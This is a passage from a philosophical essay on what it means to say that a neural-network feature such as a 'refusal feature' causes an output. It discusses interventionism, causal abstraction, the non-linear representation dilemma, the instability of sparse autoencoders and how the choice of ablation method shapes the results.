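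### The permitted contrast

h2 counts as a cause only if we consider values that the network never produces. On its two inputs, h2 is always 0. If we permit only the values it takes there, h2 does not have the two values that Woodward's definition requires, and the but-for test has nothing to compare 0 with. Both verdicts disappear without any change to the equations.

Philosophers of biology have faced a similar choice. *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity* argues that DNA and messenger RNA are the most specific causes of the order of amino acids in a protein, provided we measure specificity over relevant biological possibilities and leave out states that are only physically or logically possible.

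A contrast can also be too narrow. The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall imagines describing the pigeon's target with a variable that has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The bird pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan, so the variable satisfies both versions of Woodward's definition, but we can't infer from it how the bird responds to crimson or green. Similarly, an ablation study that compares a feature's usual strength only with zero doesn't show what happens at other strengths.

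The right contrast depends on what someone wants to know. Someone explaining how a network handles ordinary prompts can reasonably consider only the values those prompts produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats every mechanistic explanation as relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. An engineer worried that an attacker might tamper with the activations has good reason to consider h2 = −1.

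But without some restriction, the claim that a direction causes an output is almost trivial. The directions that cannot affect the output form a smaller subspace of the activations. A random direction will almost certainly lie partly outside that subspace, so pushing the activations along that direction will change the output at least slightly.

Restricting one variable at a time is not enough either. Makelov and colleagues consider an equal blend of h1 and h2, whose strength is (h1 + h2)/√2. This is about 0.71 when x is 1 and −0.71 when x is −1, so patching the blend from the run on −1 into the run on 1 gives it a strength that it takes on a real input. Yet the patch changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1), which gives h2 a value that it takes on neither input, and the output becomes 2·(−1) + 1 = −1. To exclude this case, a researcher has to restrict the hidden values jointly.

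### Mechanisms and their parts

Knowing that a feature makes a difference does not tell us how the network works. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies a mechanism's parts, how they interact, and how they are organised to produce the phenomenon. In the three-value network, the phenomenon is that the output equals the input, and the explanation is that h3 receives a copy of x and passes it to y.

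Such explanations are often incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of a researcher who finds that one MLP retrieves facts about Paris. Other components may also retrieve them, so the researcher does not yet know whether the MLP is sufficient on its own or is one of several mechanisms working together.

Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, distinguish between explaining an event by its earlier causes and explaining a phenomenon by the parts that underlie it. Suppose a balloon pops after being heated with a hair dryer. The ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, helps to explain the pop. But it does not explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact more precisely. The behavior of the gas's molecules explains that. Similarly, "F causes refusal" may explain why a model refused one request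 without explaining how it refuses.

*Constitution* is the relation between a whole and the parts that make it up, and it differs from causation. Suppose a feature's direction gives a weight of 0.6 to one neuron and 0.8 to another, and their activations are 5 and 10. The feature's strength is 0.6·5 + 0.8·10 = 11. Raising the first activation to 6 raises the strength to 11.6, but the network performs no further step in which the neuron acts on the feature, because the neurons make up the feature. The feature can still have causes in earlier layers and effects in later ones. Listing both the neurons and the feature as causes of a refusal counts the same thing twice.

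The best-known test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism comes from the philosopher Carl Craver (quoted in full in Baumgartner and Casini, 2025, *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*). A part is relevant if an experimenter can change the phenomenon by changing the part, and can also change the part by changing the phenomenon. It is irrelevant if neither is possible. Suppose we change the phenomenon in the three-value network by switching the input. h3 meets both conditions, so it is relevant. h1 changes with the input but does not affect the output, while h2 can affect the output but does not change with the input. Each meets only one condition, so Craver's test doesn't classify either as relevant or irrelevant.

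Baumgartner and Casini also explain the problem with Craver's test, which requires both manipulations to be ideal interventions in Woodward's sense. Nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts, so a manipulation of the whole also reaches the parts by a route that does not pass through the whole. This violates condition 2. Craver and others have since proposed that the parts of a mechanism are those that lie causally between its input and its output. Baumgartner and Casini object that "causally between" is unclear, and that the experimental test accompanying the proposal cannot show that something is *not* a part. At least in a network this small, the idea is clear enough. The input affects h3, and h3 affects the output, which is not true of h1 or h2.

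The table gives the verdicts for x = 1. "Observed values" are those that the hidden value takes on the network's two inputs.

| Test | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodward's definition, any value permitted | not a cause | cause | cause |
| Woodward's definition, observed values only | not a cause | not a cause | cause |
| But-for test for y = 1, any value permitted | not a cause | cause | cause |
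| But-for test for y = 1, observed values only | not a cause | not a cause | cause |
| Craver's test for parts | undecided | undecided | part |
| Lies between input and output | no | no | yes |

Whether h2 counts as a cause depends on which values we permit, under both Woodward's definition and the but-for test. If we permit the same values in both tests, they give the same results for everything in this network.

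### Applying the accounts to language models

Philosophers who write about neural networks mostly combine intervention with mechanism. Millière and Buckner compare a successful probe to decoding a word from the ripples its letters made when thrown into a pond. The ripples carry information about the word, but this does not show that the pond represents it. In *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), they cite stronger evidence from an experiment in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations made the model worse at subject-verb agreement.

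Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should study networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking them down into functional parts and systematically manipulating those parts. Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing had not predicted this mistake, and a method that highlighted the label as important would not have explained it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that responded to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to understand. The example is a good argument for looking inside networks, but finding such neurons does not by itself show how much each one contributed to the mistake.

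Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an explanation to do more than predict the right outputs. They call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate activations match the model's own over some distribution of data. Faithfulness alone is too weak, because a false explanation can meet it. For example, the explanation that the three-value network computes h = (x, 0, x) and then sets y equal to h1 is false, but it gives the right hidden values and output for both inputs. Only an intervention on one of the hidden values would expose the mistake. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require explanations in mechanistic interpretability to be causal and falsifiable, and those requirements are needed to rule out this explanation.

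A feature can also be a cause without representing anything. William Ramsey has complained that cognitive scientists call almost any causal step between input and output a representation, which makes the word empty. In response, *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes stricter conditions, under which an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto used only to soak up spilled milk has effects, but they don't depend on its information about the streets. Similarly, a direction may not represent harmfulness even if amplifying it makes a model refuse.

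Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues (2026), in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains*, criticise "causal" machine learning as a whole, which tries to discover causes from statistical patterns in data. Using the method of ordinary-language philosophy, which studies how people actually use words, they argue that causal talk in every science describes the mechanisms that matter most there, but that its meaning varies between sciences. Methods that infer causes from data usually assume that researchers have measured every common cause of the variables they study, which is rarely true in medicine or economics.

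This objection has less force against experiments on a network. Kungurtsev and colleagues are most willing to trust mathematical models of closed systems with a well-defined structure, and a network processing a fixed prompt is such a system. Their criticism applies better to the words researchers add when they describe the results. A researcher who says that a feature causes deception is using "deception", a word people normally use to explain what other people do.

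### The case for a single interventionist meaning

Interventionism gives the most plausible account of what "F causes refusal" means. It can draw many of the distinctions that pluralists cite as evidence against a single meaning. Suppose component A raises the logit for a refusal by 3 but also triggers component B, which lowers it by 3. No intervention on A alone changes the logit, so A is not a *total* cause of it. But A is a *direct* cause, because changing A changes the logit if an experimenter holds B fixed. Interventionism can also restate claims about single events, like the one about Billy's throw, as claims about combinations of interventions. Many supporters of the mechanistic account adopt Woodward's interventionist theory of causal relevance, as Siegel and Craver explain, so the two accounts don't compete here.

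Interventionism also separates what a causal claim means from how someone tests it. Cartwright has objected that interventionists confuse the concept of causation with one way of testing for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that observational data can also support a causal claim, but that the claim is still about what would happen under an intervention. This weakens Reiss's argument that different kinds of evidence imply different meanings, because a trial and an observational study can support the same claim.

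The hypothetical ablation and steering papers on F are also easy to describe in these terms. An interventionist can define a causal effect as the value of Y when an intervention sets X to x, minus its value when an intervention sets X to x′, in the same background circumstances. "Causes" can then mean the same thing in both papers, which differ only in the values and prompts they consider. In a deterministic network, every such difference has an exact value. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) even calls mechanistic interpretability a prime example of successful, exact causal discovery.

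Cartwright also complains that interventionism is "monolithic" because it lets one criterion override all others. The encyclopedia replies that she offers no uncontroversial case in which another criterion clearly gives the better verdict. Even for h2, which might look like such a case, an interventionist can say both that setting h2 to −1 would change y and that h2 makes no difference over the values it actually takes, which seems to leave nothing to dispute.

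This is a strong case for using one interventionist form for all such claims, but it does not determine what the bare sentence "F causes refusal" should mean. On Woodward's weaker definition, the sentence implies only that, in some circumstances, some change to F would change whether the model refuses. A developer could not tell from this whether to turn F up or down, by how much, or for which prompts. The stronger definition requires more uniformity but still does not specify the values. Woodward accepts that investigators choose which effect to explain partly according to their interests.

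Interventionism also does not cover everything that people want from the claim. It does not count the neurons in F as causes of F, so explaining what F consists of requires the idea of constitution. Assigning blame for a harmful answer may begin with the but-for test, but it also requires a reason to exclude remote conditions that pass the test, such as the existence of the president's grandmother. *Metaphysics of Causation* concludes that none of the main theories provides a complete reductive analysis of causation, though some help to distinguish useful concepts such as total, direct and actual causes.

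An inferentialist can take this as evidence that each account describes part of the claim's role in reasoning. On this view, interventionism mainly describes its use in predicting and controlling the network, the but-for test its use in assigning responsibility, and the mechanistic account its use in explaining how the network works. An interventionist can reply that these are different uses of facts about interventions, and that a claim's meaning is distinct from its uses.

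The disagreement matters less once researchers state which prompts and values of F they compared, because both sides can then draw much the same inferences from the full claim. If a paper reports only that F causes refusal, readers can't use any of the three accounts to work out which comparison the researchers made.

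## Choosing the variable: when a feature can be called a cause

Knowing which values of F the researchers compared is useful only if F is a well-defined variable, and picking out a direction is not enough to define one. Suppose an output y copies one activation, a, and ignores another, b. A researcher notices that their sum, s = a + b, tracks some concept, and asks whether s causes y. The question has no answer until the researcher says what else is in the causal model. If the other variable is b, then changing s while holding b fixed means changing a, so y changes and s is a cause. If the other variable is a, then changing s while holding a fixed means changing b, so y stays the same and s is not a cause. Steering along the direction of s gives a third answer, because it adds equal amounts to a and b, so raising s by 1 raises y by 0.5.

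Few single activations in a neural network correspond to a concept, so the network's structure does not determine which variables to treat as causes. Researchers who combine activations into concept-level variables have to justify choosing these variables over others.

### Causal abstraction

The most developed theory of how to do this is *causal abstraction*. A simpler causal model H is an abstraction of a network L if the two give the same answers under matching interventions. The precise definition needs two functions. The function τ turns a state of the network into a state of the simpler model, and ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the simpler model. For every permitted intervention i, they have to satisfy

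τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where Run(L_i) is the state that the network reaches after intervention i. A researcher who intervenes on the network and then translates the result must get the same answer as one who translates the intervention and carries it out on the simpler model. The *alignment map* is the part of the translation that matches activations to variables.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle that psychologists give to children and animals. The child or animal sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, also holds within the second. A simple circuit with four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1, solves the puzzle. B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2 and 0 otherwise, and B2 compares A3 and A4 in the same way. The output C is 1 if B1 equals B2 and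 0 otherwise.

They then give a small neural network that realises the circuit. Its first hidden layer has four units:

u1 = max(0, x1 − x2), u2 = max(0, x2 − x1), u3 = max(0, x3 − x4), u4 = max(0, x4 − x3).

If the first two inputs match, u1 and u2 are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1. Write p for u1 + u2 and q for u3 + u4. The rest of the network computes

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)),

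and the circuit's output C is 1 when y is 0. (The published weights have +0.99 where the calculation needs −0.99.)

| Inputs x1 to x4 | u1, u2 | u3, u4 | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The alignment map assigns u1 and u2 to B1, which is 1 if they are equal, and u3 and u4 to B2 in the same way. We can test this map by taking the run on 1, 0, 0, 0 and copying in the values of u1 and u2 from the run on 1, 1, 0, 0. All four units are then 0, so y is 0 and C is 1. The circuit gives the same result because setting B1 to 1 when B2 is 1 makes C equal to 1.

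B1 is defined on the pair of units, though, so changing only one of them can make the prediction wrong. On the input 0, 1, 0, 0, the pair is (0, 1). Copying u1 alone from the run on 1, 0, 0, 0 makes it (1, 1). The two units are now equal, so by the rule B1 would be 1 and C should be 1, but the network's y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and C is 0. No input produces (1, 1), so the map has to leave that pair untranslated, and a causal claim about B1 covers only the states that the map translates.

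Trained networks are rarely this tidy. When researchers trained networks on the same puzzle, they could not match B1 and B2 to separate groups of neurons. They succeeded after rotating the activations, which means replacing a layer's neurons with an equal number of new coordinates, each a weighted sum of the old ones. *Distributed alignment search* finds such a rotation. It runs the network on two inputs, rotates both sets of activations, copies the coordinates assigned to B1 from one run into the other, rotates back and lets the network finish. The search adjusts the rotation so that the resulting output matches the circuit's prediction as often as possible. The rate of matches on new pairs of inputs is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

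### The same behaviour with other variables

Geiger and colleagues also describe a second circuit that gives the same output as the first on all 16 inputs. Its variable D1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, like B1. But D2 computes directly from all four inputs whether the two relations agree, and C just copies D2. The table compares the circuits on the input 1, 0, 0, 0.

| | Circuit with B1 and B2 | Circuit with D1 and D2 |
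|---|---|---|
| Do the first two inputs match? | B1 = 0 | D1 = 0 |
| Other inner variable | B2 = 1 | D2 = 0 |
| Output C | 0 | 0 |
| C after setting the first-pair variable to 1 | 1 | 0 |

B1 and D1 have the same definition and the same value on every input. Yet B1 causes the output and D1 does not.

The variables of each circuit can also be recovered from those of the other, since B1 equals D1, and B2 is 1 when D1 equals D2. To imitate "set B1 to 1" in the circuit with D1 and D2, an engineer has to set D1 to 1 and also replace the equation for D2 with one that checks only whether A3 equals A4. If these two changes together count as a single intervention, then a match between the first two inputs causes the output in both circuits. If only setting D1 counts, the match causes the output only in the circuit with B1 and B2. Choosing the variables is therefore the same decision as choosing which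 interventions to permit.

An engineer can reasonably use an electronic circuit's wiring to decide which variables are real, and the same approach works for single activations in a neural network. It fails for B1 in a trained network because the candidate variables are weighted sums over a whole layer, and none of them corresponds to a single component.

### How any algorithm can fit

A rotation is a modest kind of translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that every algorithm is then an abstraction of every network, given five assumptions:

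1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as strings of text do.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, and for every possible output, some setting of the activations produces that output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network already solves the task.

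The last assumption limits what "every algorithm" means. If a network adds numbers correctly, the theorem covers every way of adding that fits inside the network, but nobody can use it to show that the network is really multiplying them.

By the second assumption, a layer's activations identify the input completely, and there are only countably many such states, so a single real number can label each state uniquely. In their proof, Sutter and colleagues construct a map in which every new coordinate is such a label, with one coordinate for each variable of the algorithm and one spare. Since each label identifies the whole state, it also determines the value that the corresponding variable should have.

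Suppose someone copies the coordinate for B1 from another run. The layer's coordinates then carry labels from two different inputs, a combination that no ordinary run produces. The map must still translate this combination back into activations, but nothing constrains which ones. By the third assumption, some activations produce whatever output the algorithm predicts, so the proof assigns the combination to those. The map is therefore a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers, and the network contributes little more than the ability to give each answer when it receives suitable activations.

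The experiments are more troubling than the theorem because they drop the assumption that the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues first trained a small network on a version of the same-or-different puzzle. With a non-linear map, itself a small neural network, agreement with the two-equality circuit was nearly perfect at every layer. With rotations, agreement fell substantially at the third layer, which on its own might suggest that the variables were no longer there. The most complex map still reached over 80 per cent agreement on an untrained network with random weights.

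A later experiment used Pythia, a family of language models that researchers can study at every stage of training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The candidate algorithm has one inner variable that records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100 per cent agreement with the algorithm on untrained models of every size. A researcher who looked only at that score would conclude that a model with random weights tracks the order of the names.

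On the puzzle, the attempt failed for one of the three candidate algorithms, which copied the first object and then did everything else in a single step. Agreement stayed near 50 per cent for every type of map, including the non-linear one. Further tests suggested that the map was too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but finding it can be hard.

### Restricting the map

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades ago, arguing that under loose definitions of computation, almost any physical system runs almost any program. Geiger and colleagues accept the new theorem and keep the permissive definition. They say a network implements an algorithm if there is any translation that makes the interventions match, because a researcher can use that translation to control the network in the algorithm's terms. They add that an implementation can be real and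 still explain very little. Anyone who wants "cause" to mean more than this has to restrict which translations are allowed.

Most researchers already permit only linear maps, such as rotations. One reason is that each part of a network begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so later parts can easily use whatever a weighted sum can extract. The restriction also blocks the translation between the two circuits, since no weighted sum of D1 and D2 is 1 exactly when they match. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, rotations came close to perfect agreement only at the end of training, and their success roughly followed the model's ability. An eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect agreement throughout training.

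This is encouraging, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. Rotations sometimes agreed with the algorithm more often than the model solved the task, so the rotation itself may produce some of the agreement. Some networks also store information non-linearly. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can record a symbol's position in a vector's size and its identity in the vector's direction. Geiger and colleagues, however, knew of no causal variable with a non-linear form in a large pretrained language model. Linearity is a sensible default for such models, but a failed search with linear maps is weak evidence that a variable is absent.

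Geiger and colleagues put more weight on generalisation. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by the circuit's method, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also solve it with arrows. If the child used a lookup table, there would be no reason to expect this. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, agreement was low. By contrast, variables found with linear maps have helped researchers predict how a model handles altered tasks, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency is changed to Turkish lira.

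A test of generalisation has to change something that the map could have memorised. The 100 per cent scores on untrained models came from sentences held out of training, but the names in those sentences had appeared in training, so the new sentences alone could not show whether the map had memorised the names.

Even if a map generalises well, other maps may generalise equally well. This is a problem of *identifiability*. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence rules out every other value. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one. The two look and weigh the same, but a magnet can tell them apart. Hypotheses that no available test can separate form an *equivalence class*, and the evidence supports the class as a whole.

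Some equivalence classes are harmless. The sparse shift autoencoder, which Joshi and colleagues discuss, learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown respects. Under its assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. Renumbering the features does not affect whether one of them causes refusal, and rescaling a feature changes only its units. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method cannot separate them, so the evidence does not support a claim that sentiment rather than topic causes the output. Separating them would require finding or writing texts in which only one of them changes, because more data of the same kind would not help.

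Identifiability is the most demanding of these requirements and the most useful, because researchers can use it to decide what further evidence to collect. But its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data arose, and nobody can be sure that these hold for a language model trained on much of the internet. Without some assumptions, recovering the underlying variables from unlabelled data is provably impossible.

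### What sparse autoencoders recover

Sparse autoencoders seem to solve the problem of choosing variables, since they propose them without any candidate algorithm or labels. If they always found the same set of features, that would be a good reason to treat the set as the network's own. To test this, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared two learned sets, or dictionaries, of 768 and 1,536 features, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. In the larger dictionary, 657 features (43 per cent), including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smaller dictionary. Adding these features to the smaller dictionary cut its reconstruction error by almost 10 per cent, so they carried information that it had missed.

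A larger dictionary can replace a smaller one's variables instead of adding to them. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, because "blue square" describes a blue square with one active feature instead of two. A researcher with the small dictionary can set "blue" to zero and ask whether the colour caused the output, but the larger dictionary has no single variable for blue. Leask and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 when they trained another autoencoder on the feature directions. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E.

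Features can differ between sparse autoencoders of the same size, so choosing an autoencoder is not only a choice about how much detail to include, which is the familiar issue of proportionality. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. Leask and colleagues had found a 94 per cent match between dictionaries of equal size in GPT-2. Part of the gap may come from the training method, since Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with an older kind of sparsity penalty were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of features active.

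*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) makes this instability look less damaging. Across models, layers and types of autoencoder, the stable features carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features had weak individual effects and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. They also tended to lie in subspaces that recurred across runs. Two runs can find the same subspace but describe it with different directions, just as two surveyors can map the same field with differently oriented axes. If a feature is unstable in this way, a causal claim about the subspace may be reproducible even when a claim about the single direction is not.

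A feature can also recur and have a clear description without reflecting anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used it to judge which highlighted words in new text had activated the feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained model. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each word's embedding with new random noise every time the word appeared.

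The likely explanation is that language is full of sparse patterns and a random network preserves many of them. However, features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A feature accurately described as "the word *bomb*" is therefore poor evidence of a learned computation, and a feature that responds to many differently worded threats is better evidence.

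Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values, in another they fixed the weights that determine when each feature activates, and in a third they let each direction move no more than about 37 degrees from its random start. These constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of causal editing, which measures whether changing features alters one fact and leaves others alone, the constrained autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

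The editing result matters most for causal claims because it shows that researchers can edit a model successfully with directions that training has barely shaped. A successful edit therefore does not establish that the direction is one of the network's own variables. An edit can also work through a pathway that is normally inactive. The editing result does not show, however, that trained features have no effects.

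Before these tests, Korznikov and colleagues had built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so that they could check what the autoencoders found. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. Their reconstructions still accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43 per cent of the features, and 99.9 per cent in an easier setting where all features were equally common. So sparse autoencoders can find the right variables under favourable conditions, but a good reconstruction does not show that they have done so.

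*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes another way that ablating features can mislead researchers. A specialised feature can absorb a broader one. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for harmful requests and another for requests about explosives. The explosives feature may come to carry the information that the request is harmful, leaving the general feature inactive on those prompts. Setting the general feature to zero would then change nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that harmfulness plays no part in the model's refusal.

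### How much of the choice is subjective

A sceptic could conclude from this that the choice of variables is irreducibly subjective, and so is every causal claim that depends on it. Causal methods start from a set of variables and cannot supply it. Restricting maps to linear ones and setting the size of a dictionary are both modelling decisions. Letting an algorithm find the features only moves the decision to the choice of algorithm and training data. In the end, researchers accept a variable called "truthfulness" because it matches what they expected when they look at examples.

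The premises are largely right, but the last step does not follow. Once a researcher has specified the direction F, the operation that changes it, the prompts, and a rule for counting refusals, the network's equations determine the number of refusals. Someone who thinks the definition of F is silly can object to the question, but they will get the same count if they run the experiment. The circuits with B1 and D1 are also consistent with each other, because setting B1 and setting D1 are different operations.

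Some choices of variable are better than others. The map that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names failed on others, regardless of what anyone preferred. We choose a variable for a purpose, but how well it serves that purpose depends largely on the network.

Choosing a variable takes more judgement when the fit is imperfect. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the circuit except on one pair of unequal inputs, which it treats as equal. One could say that the network has a variable for sameness that is sometimes wrong, or a variable for "same, or this particular pair" that is always right. The second description is more accurate, but the first is simpler and explains why the output is a mistake. A researcher who always chose the perfectly accurate description could never say that a network misrepresents anything. The choice depends partly on what the network is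 supposed to do, which researchers cannot learn from its weights.

Naming the feature is the most subjective part of choosing a variable. Whether a direction deserves the label "deception" depends on what people mean by deception, which no experiment on the network can settle. Researchers can still open the judgement to criticism by publishing their definition, the examples they labelled and the rate at which independent labellers agreed. Others can then dispute the label without repeating the experiment.

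The sceptic's argument does defeat claims to uniqueness. If we find an equally good set of variables without F, it can still be true that F causes refusal on these prompts, but not that F is *the* refusal feature.

### Checks before naming a feature as a cause

The following checks on a feature such as F come before any intervention and cannot replace it. The third check uses Lamsiyah and colleagues' standards for descriptions.

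1. Write down the variable in full: the model, the layer, the token position, the direction or subspace, and what stays fixed when it changes. If two readers could carry out "raise F by 1" differently, the definition is incomplete.
2. Train the autoencoder again with other random seeds and at least one other dictionary size. If F does not return but its subspace does, make the claim about the subspace. If F splits into several features, test them together as well as separately.
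3. Test the description on text that played no part in writing it, including difficult negative cases. If the label is "harmful request", F should stay quiet on a history essay about bombs and respond to a politely worded request for a poison. Check also whether a narrower feature has taken over some of the cases.
4. Put a network with random weights, and an autoencoder with random directions, through the same procedure. Only the margin over these baselines counts as evidence that F reflects something the network learned.
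5. If a learned alignment map picked out the variable, report the agreement for simpler and more complex maps alongside the network's own accuracy on the task. Then test the map on names, topics or formats that it has never met.
6. List the rival variables that fit the same evidence, and look for inputs on which they come apart. If every harmful prompt in the data is also phrased as a command, F may track commands. Harmless commands and harmful questions would separate the two. If no such inputs are available, the claim should name both possibilities.

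## Choosing the intervention: what counts as changing only the feature

Two researchers who agree on the direction F, the layer and the prompts can still disagree about how to change F. Suppose F has a strength of 6 on harmful requests and 2 on harmless ones, and later layers turn it into a refusal score of max(0, F − 3), so a harmful request scores 3. The table shows what five common interventions do to that score, given equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

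| Intervention | F becomes | Refusal score | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | What happens without any contribution from F? |
| Mean ablation | 4 | 1 | What happens if F is the same on every prompt? |
| Resampled ablation (copy F from a random prompt) | 6 or 2, equally often | 3 or 0, averaging 1.5 | How much does it matter that F matches the prompt? |
| Patching from a harmless version of the request | 2 | 0 | What happens if F responds as though the request were harmless? |
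| Steering by adding 4 | 10 | 7 | What happens if F is stronger than the prompt makes it? |

Removing F lowers the score by 3, 2 or 1.5, depending on what "removing" means. Mean and resampled ablation give different results because the score stays constant when F is below 3, so the score at the average value of F differs from the average score.

The methods also disturb different things. Zero is an ordinary value for a sparse autoencoder feature, which is inactive on most inputs, but it has no special status for an arbitrary direction. In this example F is never 0 or its mean, 4, so zero ablation and mean ablation both use values that no prompt produces. Resampling uses only real values of F, but it can combine the value from a harmless prompt with everything else from a harmful one. Patching from a matched prompt has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the harmless version is also more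 polite, and F responds to politeness, the patch carries over that difference too.

Steering is easy to confuse with *clamping*, which sets a feature to the same value on every input. Adding 4 to F gives 10 on harmful requests and 6 on harmless ones, so F still distinguishes them. Clamping F at 10 removes the difference. According to Yetman, Anthropic's researchers clamped the feature in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment at ten times its original value.

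### What else moves

Changing the activations along one feature's direction also changes the value of every feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it. If features F and G have directions φ and ψ of length 1, and their dot product φᵀψ is 0.3, adding 10 to F raises G by 3. A list of 768 activations can have at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model has more than 768 features, some of their directions must overlap.

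Sparse autoencoders add a problem of their own, because they reconstruct activations imperfectly. A researcher who changes one feature and then replaces the activations with the new reconstruction has also deleted the reconstruction error, and the output may change for that reason alone. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the remedy, which for a single feature is

h′ = h + (α′ − α)φ,

where α is the feature's old strength and α′ its new one. This keeps the error and adds only the intended change. They point out that the result may still lie outside the model's natural range.

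The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed a check for side effects, which Yetman discusses. An edit that targets one property passes the check for a second property if probes for the second still predict it about as well as before. After someone removes F, for example, a probe for the request's topic should still work. If the probe fails, the same activations may carry both kinds of information, and a change in the output could be due to the loss of either. Passing is weaker evidence, because the check covers only properties for which someone has trained a probe.

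### Actions and interventions

An intervention in a causal model is an operation on the model's equations, so it changes exactly what its definition says, whereas an action is something a person does to the system the model describes. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) use a short dialogue to show how easily people confuse the two.

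Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Both have a mean of 0, A has a variance of 1, B has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. He knows that no hidden factor affects both, but he doesn't know which one causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she says that A's distribution won't change if Omar sets B to 5.

Omar tries to set B to 5, but his first attempt makes B vary around 0 with a variance of 7. On his second attempt B is always 5, but A is always 1, and Sofia tells him that he has intervened on A as well. On his third attempt B is always 5 and A has its usual distribution. Sofia concludes that she was right.

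Sofia has learned nothing, because her test of whether Omar intervened only on B assumes the result she predicted. She would have rejected any other result. If B caused A, setting B to 5 would give A a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5. But if Omar had reported those numbers, Sofia could have told him that he had moved A again.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Consider four reasonable rules for deciding when an action counts as an intervention:

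- An action that has exactly the results the model predicts for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- One action cannot count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An action that creates a dependence between variables that the model's arrows rule out is not an intervention.

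Suppose we accept all four, and an action counts as setting B to 5. The action creates no forbidden dependence, so the model predicts its results exactly under some intervention, perhaps a complicated one on several variables. The action therefore also counts as that intervention. But one action cannot count as two interventions with different predictions, so the model must also predict these results for setting B to 5. So an action counts as an intervention only if the model predicts its results correctly. No experiment can then refute a model that fits the original observations.

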